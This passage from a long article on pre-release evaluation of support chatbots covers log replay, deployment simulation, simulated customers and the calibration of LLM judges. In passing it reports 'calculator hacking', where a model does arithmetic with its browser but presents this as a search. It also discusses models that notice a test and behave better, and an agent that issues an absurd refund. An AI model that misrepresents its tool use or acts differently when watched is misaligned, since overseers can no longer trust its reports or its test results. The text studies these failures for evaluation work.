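However, the history also includes work the old assistant did. If the log is cut after the identity check, a candidate that never checks anyone's identity will pass. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of tool use in conversation, warns that correct earlier replies can act as examples. A model may copy their style or learn the order of tool calls from them, and so score higher on later turns than it would in use.

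*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compared models that wrote their own side of a conversation with models given a fixed history written by GPT-5.5. On tasks where models tended to use out-of-date information, the fixed history usually improved results, which suggests that the models' own earlier replies had been misleading them. It made little difference on tasks that tested for acting too early. Regenerating one reply is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the candidate issues a refund too soon, but a poor way to check whether it still uses the customer's new delivery address six messages after the change.

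### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues based their forecasts of misbehaviour on regenerated replies. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
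4. Fix a grader prompt for each kind on the list, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false statements about what a tool had returned.

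The researchers compared these forecasts with two simpler ones. One came from OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse difficult prompts that have caused misbehaviour before. These tests cover nine of the 20 kinds, so three releases gave 27 rates. Of these, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the tests predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts. Over all 27 rates, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

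The other simple forecast assumes that each rate will stay the same as the previous model's, and deployment simulation did not beat it overall. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A team can't use this difference to choose between the two forecasts, because it learns which rates changed only after release.

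The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, a day before they looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the results, but not made entirely before release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error factor of 1.5. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from about 2 to 322 in 100,000, so any forecast that put common misbehaviour above rare misbehaviour would correlate well.

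The worst forecast, wrong by a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser tool but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. But when the researchers applied step 3 to GPT-5.1, the earlier release that introduced calculator hacking, they concluded that this step would have revealed the problem in advance.

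To find out where the errors came from, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the traffic matched real use, any remaining difference came from the test environment. To isolate the effect of changed traffic, they compared GPT-5.4's regenerated replies in its own conversations with those in GPT-5.2's. They used these comparisons to trace most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, to the environment. They suspect the cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and the software in live use, which they say they have since fixed.

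The shop can run the same check before it tests any candidate. It has the current assistant regenerate its replies in recent conversations, then grades the new replies alongside the originals. If 88% of the original refund replies pass but only 80% of the regenerated ones do, the test environment is probably at fault, because the assistant hasn't changed.

Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation because simulating several turns had not noticeably improved the forecasts in early experiments. This result may not apply to the shop, because the graders in that study looked for faults visible in a single reply, whereas a refund takes several replies to succeed or fail.

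### Whether the model notices the test

Replayed conversations also look real. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with customers, which would make the results misleading.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of conversations was real or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of every traditional test set as tests, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about oversight and found them in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of traditional tests.

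In this experiment, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A different candidate might notice that another model wrote the earlier replies. The shop could also reveal the test through details it invents, such as calling every test customer Jane Doe, even if the messages are realistic.

### Replaying recorded results with Chronicle

Recorded results let a test continue beyond one reply without touching live systems. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an open tool that turns a recorded failure into a regression test for the code around a model.

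Developers mark the boundaries in their code, the points where the assistant calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle saves the input and output of each boundary as the assistant runs. In a full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so the run repeats exactly and makes no model calls. In a cut-point replay, developers choose some boundaries to run live with new code, and the others return their saved outputs.

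One of the paper's examples is a refund in which the assistant used the order number as the amount. At the shop, a customer with order 4821 would receive $4,821 for a $40 kettle. The developers fix this by adding a cap to the refund tool, and the cut-point test works as follows:

1. The first model call returns its saved output, which asks for the same absurd refund.
2. The refund tool runs live with the new code, in a test environment where it can't move money.
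3. The last model call also runs live and receives the tool's new response.
4. A check in code confirms that the cap blocked the refund.

The same check can't detect a refund cap if the test uses full stubbing, in which every boundary returns its recorded output. The refund tool never runs in such a test, so the recorded $4,821 refund appears whether or not the developers have added a cap.

Chawla and Koul compared the two methods on six recorded incidents, including the refund, an oversized share sale and the deletion of a live file. The cut-point tests failed the faulty code in all six and passed both the fixed code and a harmless edit, while full stubbing failed every version.

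They also made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", to see which ones the tests would catch. The cut-point tests caught 51 and full stubbing caught none. Of the 141 changes the cut-point tests missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and the other 31 affected only details that the check ignored, such as a status label. None of the missed changes let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording tests only one input. A recording of a $4,821 refund can't show whether a $100 cap also blocks a $101 refund, so the shop would need several recordings or invented inputs close to the limit.

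This small benchmark uses three-step incidents. Its failures, fixes and checks were written together, and preset outputs replaced the model calls. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how many faults it would catch in a real product.

Cut-point replay suits a change to the refund tool much better than a new prompt or model. To test a new prompt, the model has to run live from the start, and it may look up something that the old version didn't. Chronicle stops the test if the candidate calls a replayed boundary more or fewer times than in the recording, but it doesn't detect the same calls made in a different sequence. The shop should also compare the inputs of each call, because otherwise the replay could return the saved record of a different order from the one the model looked up.

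### Rebuilding the environment

If the shop restores its order database to its state when the conversation began, the candidate can look up any order and get a sensible result. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) goes further by saving the complete state of the system, including changes that tools have made, just before each user message. Testers can try several customer replies from the same point without repeating the earlier turns.

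Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the software company Datadog rebuilds environments for an agent that searches measurements, error logs and other signals for the cause of a technical failure. One early feature gave the agent the name of the affected service at the start. This helped in a few test cases but brought in many irrelevant signals and made other investigations worse. The team noticed only when failures became widespread inside the company.

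Datadog first tested each of the agent's tools separately, but many failures arose when the agent combined correct results in the wrong way. The team also tried rerunning live investigations, which failed because the systems kept changing and the signals eventually expired. It then built test cases that pair the true cause, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the signals available at the time. The snapshot stores the structure of the signals and the queries needed to find them, instead of the raw data.

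The first snapshots contained only signals related to the true cause, so the agent had nothing irrelevant to mislead it and did better on them than in real investigations. The team therefore added components that had not contributed to the failure but had similar names or belonged to the same team or platform.

The correction took a lot of work because the original signals had expired and Datadog had to discard many of its early cases and generate new ones. This cut the number of cases by 35% and the pass rate by about 11%. Barton says the new results predict how the agent performs in production, though the account gives no figures.

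The shop could make the same mistake by building a test database with one customer and one order, where any lookup would find the cracked kettle. In the real database, the customer may have bought two kettles a month apart, and another customer may have the same name. The test database should include these records, or the suite will never catch an assistant that refunds the wrong kettle. The shop also has to save the records at the time of the conversation, before they change.

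Sometimes a team can't restore everything that the tools depend on, such as web pages or another company's systems. A language model can then play the part of the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to an agent. The model that imitated the tools could draw on four sources:

- the original run, so that an identical call could receive the identical result
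- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then saw a real run and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these sources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The second result shows only that this detector, based on GPT-5.4, could not tell the runs apart. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in the real runs.

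Simulating tools is riskier for refunds than for background information. A language model that simulates a refund call could confirm a payment that the shop's real system would refuse. The shop is better off using a test copy of its refund service and simulating the courier's tracking page.

### Simulating the customer

A simulated customer can respond to whatever the candidate version writes, so a test can cover the whole conversation. Shopify extracts the goals of real conversations with merchants and has a language model pursue those goals in a conversation with each candidate version.

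*Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots* (Gong and Bamba, 2026) describes a similar system at a food-delivery company. A language model reads each support transcript and writes a scenario with the customer's story, characteristics and type of problem. A second model plays the customer. The chatbot's tool calls go to a substitute server, which can return the original order or a modified version, such as one with a fraud warning. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system shifts the dates in old orders so that the intervals between events stay the same.

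In a simplified example from Gong and Bamba, a customer's order arrived without three cookies and some pulled pork. The chatbot offers $55 in credit, a $55 refund, or a new delivery with $10 in credit. The simulated customer asks how long a refund takes and how credit differs from a refund, then chooses the refund. The LLM judge passes the chatbot on identifying the problem and on empathy but fails it for not following policy and for repeating itself. A test that regenerated only one reply might not have revealed the repetition.

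The example also shows a weakness, since the simulated customer is more patient than many real ones would be. The scenario describes the customer as both frustrated and polite, but the simulated customer thanks the chatbot three times and asks one careful question after another.

A team can limit the simulator's influence by using the logged messages for as long as they fit the new conversation. In the kettle case, the test would use the real customer's words until the candidate asks about a replacement, and then the simulator would take over. The team needs a reliable way to decide when a logged message no longer fits, and a language model making that decision will sometimes be wrong.

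### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. On the paper's 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

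Most simulated users made the assistant's job easier. They often gave a name, email address, order number and date all at once, whereas a person might write only that they needed help with a return. When GPT-4o played the user, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. If the simulated kettle customer gives the order number and postcode at the start, the test can't show whether the candidate would ask for them.

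Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more human persona for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more realistic, but the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained specifically to imitate people did no better than the best general models. Assistants succeeded less often with these four than with people, and the researchers think this is because the models had difficulty following the tasks.

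Simulated users can also make an assistant look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 shopping tasks based on how many times out of five an assistant had completed them with a simulated user. The assistant succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had never completed with the simulated user, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had completed three times. Chance explains part of this, since the assistant may have failed all five attempts at a task through bad luck. The figures are also rough because there were only three tasks at each level.

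The choice of simulator also affects the success rate. In a larger set of 115 tasks, Seshadri and colleagues found that the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time when one model simulated the user and 75.9% when another did. The shop should therefore use the same simulator for the baseline and the candidate. Otherwise, a change of simulator could look like a nine-point improvement in the assistant.

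The simulated results also matched the human results less closely for some groups. The average gap was 11.7 points for US participants who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. A suite that simulates only one way of speaking could miss a fault that mostly affects speakers of African American Vernacular English.

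The people in these two studies were playing assigned roles, so they had no reason to give up on the task. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified both the simulated message and the real one.

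The simulator was quite good at imitating customers who eventually paid, but it made those who didn't pay seem more interested than they were. Among the non-payers, resistance appeared in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones. Signs that the customer was considering the purchase appeared in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error, but mostly by making its versions of the eventual buyers too reluctant.

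Support customers have a problem to solve, so they may be more persistent than people who receive a sales pitch, but some of them give up too. According to Warne and colleagues, DoorDash's simulated customers usually ask for a human only after the chatbot has had several chances. If the shop's simulated customers wait as long, a candidate that asks an unnecessary question may pass even though some real customers would have left.

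### Simulators that inherit the old assistant's faults

Teams often give a simulator a description of the customer, such as "easily frustrated", based on the whole logged conversation. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that the old assistant may have caused the frustration by giving bad answers. If so, the simulated customer will be frustrated with a new version however well it answers.

Their numerical example shows how this can hide an improvement. An old shopping assistant recommends each of two products half the time. Customers buy the better one 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the logged conversations end in a purchase. A team labels each conversation by whether the customer bought something, and trains a simulator to act out those labels. A new assistant that always recommends the better product would have a true success rate of 80%. But half of the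 simulated customers still have the label "buys", so its simulated success rate is 50%.

The researchers found related distortions in simulated users. Real users in their sample of public chats wrote an average of 4.3 messages per conversation, while a model simulating users from a summary of the full conversation wrote 8.6. About 41% of the simulated users wrote highly detailed requests, compared with 11.5% of the real ones. Limiting conversation length lowered the average to 4.5 messages, but 38% of the simulated users still wrote highly detailed requests.

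The distortion was also large when a simulator was used with an unfamiliar assistant. Real users of a very terse shopping assistant wrote 11.7 words per message and expressed negative feelings 11.9% of the time. A simulator trained in the usual way on conversations with other assistants wrote 25.4 words per message and expressed negative feelings 26.8% of the time.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose using only traits the customer had before the conversation began. The shop could write "has little patience and wants the money back today" instead of "becomes angry and asks for a human". They also suggest telling the simulator what kind of assistant it is talking to. After each reply, the simulator would update the customer's mood using only what has happened so far. With both changes, the simulated users of the terse assistant wrote 11.8 words per message and were negative 12.2% of the time,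 almost the same as real users.

### Checking a simulator before relying on it

DoorDash compared its simulator with live traffic on questions about order status. The chatbot escalated 46% of 302 simulated conversations and 44% of 175 real ones. This is encouraging, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 9 points. The rates could also match even if the chatbot escalated different kinds of conversation in simulation than in live traffic.

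DoorDash's scenarios also record signs of escalation from the original transcripts. The simulator might therefore reproduce the old escalation rate even if the chatbot had changed. A stronger test would check whether the simulator reproduces the difference between two versions whose live escalation rates clearly differ.

The shop can also use Chen's method, which is to cut real conversations just before a customer message, have the simulator write that message, and compare the simulated messages with the real ones for politeness, detail and signs of giving up. The assistant's earlier replies are the same for both, so they can't explain any difference.

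Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a smaller set of the simulated tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking of the versions stays the same. At the shop, staff could play the customer in 30 of the 150 cases with both the baseline and the candidate. Thirty cases are too few to measure a small difference, but the transcripts would show whether the candidate can handle a customer who writes only "kettle broken, want refund".

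## Checking graders against human judgement

Simulated conversations still need to be graded, and graders make mistakes. Before the shop lets an LLM judge block or approve a change, its staff should label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's.

### Consistent graders and correct graders

Consistency is the easiest property to test because it needs no human labels. The team runs the judge twice on the same replies and counts how often the verdict changes. The test is worth running because erratic verdicts add noise to every score. But it doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct, since a judge that passed every reply would be perfectly consistent.

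A stable verdict can also mean that the judge is ignoring the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment that kept medical conversations and responses fixed but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so a correct judge would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA, both open models. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The shop can run a similar test by telling its judge that the refund window is 14 days instead of 30, then checking whether the verdict changes on a refund requested after 20 days.

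Agreement among several judges is also weak evidence that they match human judgement. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewriting the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most brought the judges closer to one another but not to people. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses did little to increase agreement among the judges. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random edits than after the targeted ones, though chance could explain the differences.

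How closely judges agree with people also depends on what they are rating. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same answers to questions about culture. For task quality, agreement between judges and people was 88% of the level among people. For two more subjective rubrics, it was only 58% and 66%. A judge that does well on the shop's grounding criteria may still do badly on tone, so the team should test it on each separately.

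### Measuring agreement with people

Suppose staff label 95 of 100 refund replies good and 5 bad. One grader passes all 100 replies. Another passes 90 of the good replies and fails 4 of the bad ones.

| Measure | Passes everything | Makes some distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed | 95 of 95 | 90 of 95 |
| Bad replies failed | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.54 |
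| Sensitivity | 100% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.75 |

Percentage agreement is the share of replies on which the grader and the staff give the same verdict. The useless grader scores highest on this measure.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. Staff pass 95% of replies and the first grader passes 100%, so p_e is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. The second grader passes 91 replies in total, so p_e is 0.95 × 0.91 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.869, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) = 0.54.

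Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. Youden's J is their sum minus 1. A grader that passes replies at random has a J of about 0.

Kappa changes with the mix of good and bad replies, even if the grader stays the same. If half the replies were bad and the second grader kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its agreement would fall to 87% but its kappa would rise to 0.75. Published figures show the same effect. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people on rubric violations 86.7% of the time, less often than the shop's second grader, but its kappa was 0.71. The people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

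The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend directly on the share of good replies. A team can also use them to correct an overall pass rate for the grader's mistakes. J is a convenient summary, but it treats both kinds of error as equally serious. For account takeovers, where wrongly passing a reply could hide a theft, specificity matters more.

Five bad replies are far too few to measure specificity. If the grader correctly identifies 4 out of 5, the Wilson interval is about 38% to 96%. If it identifies 40 out of 50, the interval narrows to 67% to 89%. The calibration set (the labelled replies used to measure the grader) therefore needs many more bad replies than a random sample would supply.

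Failure-seeking sampling is a better way to find these bad replies than collecting the ones that the judge failed, because it doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. Collecting only failed replies would miss the bad ones that the judge wrongly passed, so the judge's specificity would look almost perfect. The team can also add some replies drawn at random.

### How people label the sample

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, recommends finding one principal expert whose judgement sets the standard. For a support chatbot, this might be the director of customer service. The guide warns developers against taking the role themselves. The expert gives each response a pass or a fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The guide suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new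 kinds of failure appear.

A single expert gives consistent direction, but one person's labels can't show whether others would apply the rubric the same way. Shopify has at least three product experts label each conversation on several criteria. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used less labelling. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the main question, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert, and 0.54 between the two experts. Without the second figure, the researchers might have blamed the judge for struggling with a distinction that people also found difficult.

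The shop could have its refund expert label 300 replies and a second person label 100 of those. At two minutes per label, this would take a little over 13 hours. Both people need the order record, the date and the policy in force, because they can't tell whether a reply is right to promise $40 without checking the price of the kettle. They shouldn't know which version of the assistant wrote a reply.

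When the two labellers disagree, they can compare their written reasons. Sometimes one of them has missed a message or misread a date. If the rubric is unclear, they should agree on what it means and reword it. A third person can decide the remaining disputes. The team should calculate agreement from the original labels, because people naturally agree after talking through their differences.

The team then has to use separate sets of replies to improve the judge and to test it. Developers might use 100 labelled replies to revise the judge's prompt, including a few as examples, and then test the judge on the other 200, which it hasn't seen. If they study its mistakes on those 200 and revise the prompt again, they have used those replies for tuning too and need newly labelled ones for the next test.

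Keeping labels blind matters most for the test set. During tuning, reading the judge's critiques can help. An expert at Honeycomb, a software company, realised from them that he had been inconsistent on some edge cases (hamel.dev). After three rounds of changes to the prompt, the judge and the expert agreed more than 90% of the time. About half of the examples were failures, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with him only about 50% of the time.

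### Why criteria change during labelling

People often find out what they want from a response only by reading responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine developers use EvalGen to evaluate names and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several possible graders for each and keeps those that best match the user's own grades.

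Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first rejected any output containing something other than a proper noun. After seeing how common this was, they wanted to accept outputs in which most entities were proper nouns. Another participant hadn't considered whether "#Nike" should count as "Nike" until both forms turned up. Some went back to change earlier grades, while one gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent.

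The sessions were short and the task was new to the participants, so some of this was probably ordinary learning. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the particular model's behaviour. If so, a new model could lead people to change their criteria again. Later tools allow for changing criteria. Attune, described in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring rules by comparing outputs that people have placed in the same score group with outputs in other groups.

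A team can plan for criteria drift by labelling a small first batch, revising the rubric and then relabelling the batch. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The team also needs to date each later change to the rubric and recheck any earlier labels it affects.

Some changes lower the standard instead of clarifying it. If the assistant rarely says when a refund will arrive, tired staff may start to pass replies that leave this out. Such a change should need approval from whoever owns the refund policy. Otherwise, the labels would just describe what the assistant already does.

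### When experts disagree for good reasons

Clearer wording won't settle every dispute. Suppose the shop refuses a late refund. One experienced employee wants the reply to mention the manufacturer's warranty, while another thinks this only raises false hopes. If the company has a preference, the rubric can include it. Otherwise, the case can accept either reply, as the borderline escalation cases do.

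The team should keep each person's label instead of storing only the majority verdict, because a two-to-one vote is weaker evidence about a reply than a unanimous one. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of turns. On those unanimous turns, the judge's score for agreement with people was 0.93 when it answered yes or no and 0.63 when it used a scale. The judge did worse where people were divided, so a calibration set of only unanimous cases would make it look better than it is on ordinary replies.

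*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a review of LLM labelling across 14 studies, also found that models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people disagreed about among themselves. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. This is a reason to read the disputed replies before replacing the judge, although a judge can also be plainly wrong about a difficult reply.

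### Whether human agreement is a ceiling

Shopify treats agreement among people as the highest level its judges can reach. For Sidekick, its assistant for merchants, repeated changes to the judges' prompts raised kappa between judges and humans from 0.02, barely better than chance, to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among people. Shopify then replaces the judge with a human at random in some conversations and trusts the judge if it is hard to tell which was used. It doesn't report how many conversations it used, and with few, even a mediocre judge could be hard to tell from a person. It also doesn't report whether the 0.61 came from conversations kept out of the tuning.

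A judge can agree with human experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Suppose three experts each label 10% of replies wrongly, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies. A perfect judge would agree with each expert on 90% of replies and with their majority verdict on 97.2%. Comparing the judge's agreement with the majority to the experts' agreement with one another therefore favours the judge, because the majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than any one expert's labels.

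*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer human baseline, comparing each rater with the median of the others. It tested judges on code summaries, descriptions of code changes and readability ratings. The best judge from each original study scored below this human baseline overall. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement, and neither did two methods that combine several judging agents.

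Judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the items that people disputed most. Much of this advantage can come from how researchers select those items. In the example of the three experts, suppose we count only the replies on which the first two disagree. One of them must be wrong each time, so each is right on half of these replies, while the third is still right on 90%. The third looks far better, although all three are equally good. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place, that person showed the same kind of advantage as GPT-4-turbo on disputed code summaries.

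The method needs at least four raters to work well, and most shops can't spare that many for every reply. The shop could have four of its experts label the same 50 replies once to learn how much they disagree. If a judge does worse than they do on those replies, it has room to improve. A judge that matches them could still share their mistakes.

### False alarms at MagicSchool

Millions of teachers use MagicSchool's AI tools. The company runs LLM judges on samples of the tools' past output, and analysts review the responses the judges fail. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judges failed so many acceptable responses that analysts had little time for the real problems.

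Over six months, 2.5 million evaluations produced 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined all of these failures and did not confirm 94% of them. The second model makes mistakes too, so some of the unconfirmed failures may have been real. It didn't check the roughly 2.4 million passes, so we can't tell from this check how many of those were bad responses.

The team made three kinds of change to 21 judges, each of which looks for one type of failure.

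The first was to require unanimous failures. A judge grades the same response up to five times and sends it to the main review queue only if every run fails it. The runs stop as soon as one passes the response, so most responses need little more than a single call.

The second was to choose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many questions of tone and teaching, GPT-5.4 for checking structure and mathematics, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for one cheaper judge.

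The third was to soften the rubrics so that only clear and substantial failures count. The old rubric for flattery could fail a response for three phrases of praise close together, even if the response also corrected the student's work in detail. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must clearly crowd out the teaching.

The team measured the effect on two synthetic sets. They used a benchmark of 2,482 difficult but mostly acceptable cases to measure how often the judges flagged a problem, and a second set of 570 severe failures to check whether the softened judges still caught obvious problems.

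| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Alarms that reviewers confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were real failures) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

False alarms fell by 99%, a big improvement for the analysts even if the exact precision figures are off. But the team chose its settings using the same benchmark, so results on new cases may be worse. Reviewers also checked the 88 later alarms by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier 4,002. Confirmed failures rose by 19, so either the old judges missed some real failures or the earlier review dismissed them.

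Repeated runs seem to have reduced alarms less than changes to the rubrics did. If a judge wrongly failed a good response 4% of the time and each run were independent, three runs would all fail it only about 0.006% of the time. But when the team ran each of three judges three times instead of once, without changing their rubrics, alarms fell by only about 40%. The same model tends to repeat its mistakes. With a single run, one reading-level judge went from alarms on 11.28% of cases to none after changes to its rubric and model.

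Requiring unanimity can also let bad responses through. If runs are independent, a judge that catches 80% of bad responses in a single run would catch only 51% if all three runs had to fail a response. The severe set partly guards against this risk. The team rejected one softened safety rubric because it passed a reply that answered a student's schoolwork question but ignored a clear sign of distress.

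### What the severe cases can't show

MagicSchool's judges may still miss failures in real use, despite their perfect score on severe failures. Each judge was tested on between 12 and 79 cases. For a judge that caught 12 out of 12, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate starts at 73.5%. More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't fix a larger problem. The team kept only unambiguous failures on which people and several LLM judges already agreed, so the set is bound to be easy for similar judges.

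Suppose that 1,000 of the shop's monthly conversations contain a bad reply, of which 100 are as obvious as the severe cases. A judge that catches all 100 but only 30% of the other 900 finds 370 of the 1,000, a recall of 37%. On a test set of only severe cases, the same judge would have a recall of 100%. Such a set also can't include kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

To estimate recall in real traffic, the shop has to read random conversations that the judge passed, as in the refund filter example. When failures are rare, it has to read many conversations to find any. Rohlfs and colleagues dropped random production cases from their benchmark because these contained too few real failures to affect the results. They accept missing borderline failures in a queue that guides product decisions, but say the same rule would be inappropriate for moderation that protects users in real time.

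### When the judge model changes

The pass rate on MagicSchool's test of factual accuracy once fell from 97% to 11% because a vendor had upgraded the model behind the judge. The assistant hadn't become worse, but staff had to investigate before they could rule out a real failure.

A smaller change could go unnoticed. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama as judges. Using fixed prompts, the models graded passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with human labels. Newer versions were not consistently better.

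With one simple prompt, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 55.8% to 35.6% on queries from 2019. The regression rate, which counts cases the old model graded correctly and the new one got wrong, was 28.0%. The paper describes this rate as a share of the old model's correct grades, but agreement fell too far for that, so it must be a share of all cases. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the rate was only 2.3%.

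The effect also depended on the prompt. A more elaborate prompt, which had the model grade each passage against a list of questions, reduced the regression rate for the GPT change to 11.5%. But for the move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, it raised the rate from 4.8% to 11.5%. In 18.3% of the Gemini Flash regressions under this prompt, the new version reasoned soundly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning, according to a model that classified the errors. This is another reason to let code combine the verdicts on separate criteria.

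The shop should pin its judge to an exact version and record that version with every score. When it has to switch, it can run the old and new judges on the same stored replies, including the labelled ones. The replies haven't changed, so any difference in the pass rate comes from the judge. The shop should also regrade the baseline with the new judge before comparing a candidate with the baseline.

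### Faulty answer keys

Graders written in code can be consistently wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after several repairs. The problems Anthropic lists include overly strict number matching, unclear task descriptions and tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. The model's setup also changed, so the 53-point rise doesn't measure the effect of the grading faults alone.

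Such faults can also favour the wrong model. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that the instructions for some of its tasks gave a target score lower than the one the grader required. Models that followed the instructions failed, and so did worse than models that ignored the stated target.

The shop's answer key might list a $40 refund for the damaged kettle, even though the policy also refunds the $5 delivery charge on damaged goods. A correct assistant would then fail every trial. According to Anthropic, a pass rate of zero over many trials is more often a sign of a broken task than of an incapable assistant. The team should read transcripts from cases that always fail and from some that always pass, since a faulty key can also let a wrong refund pass.

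### Biases toward length, position and family

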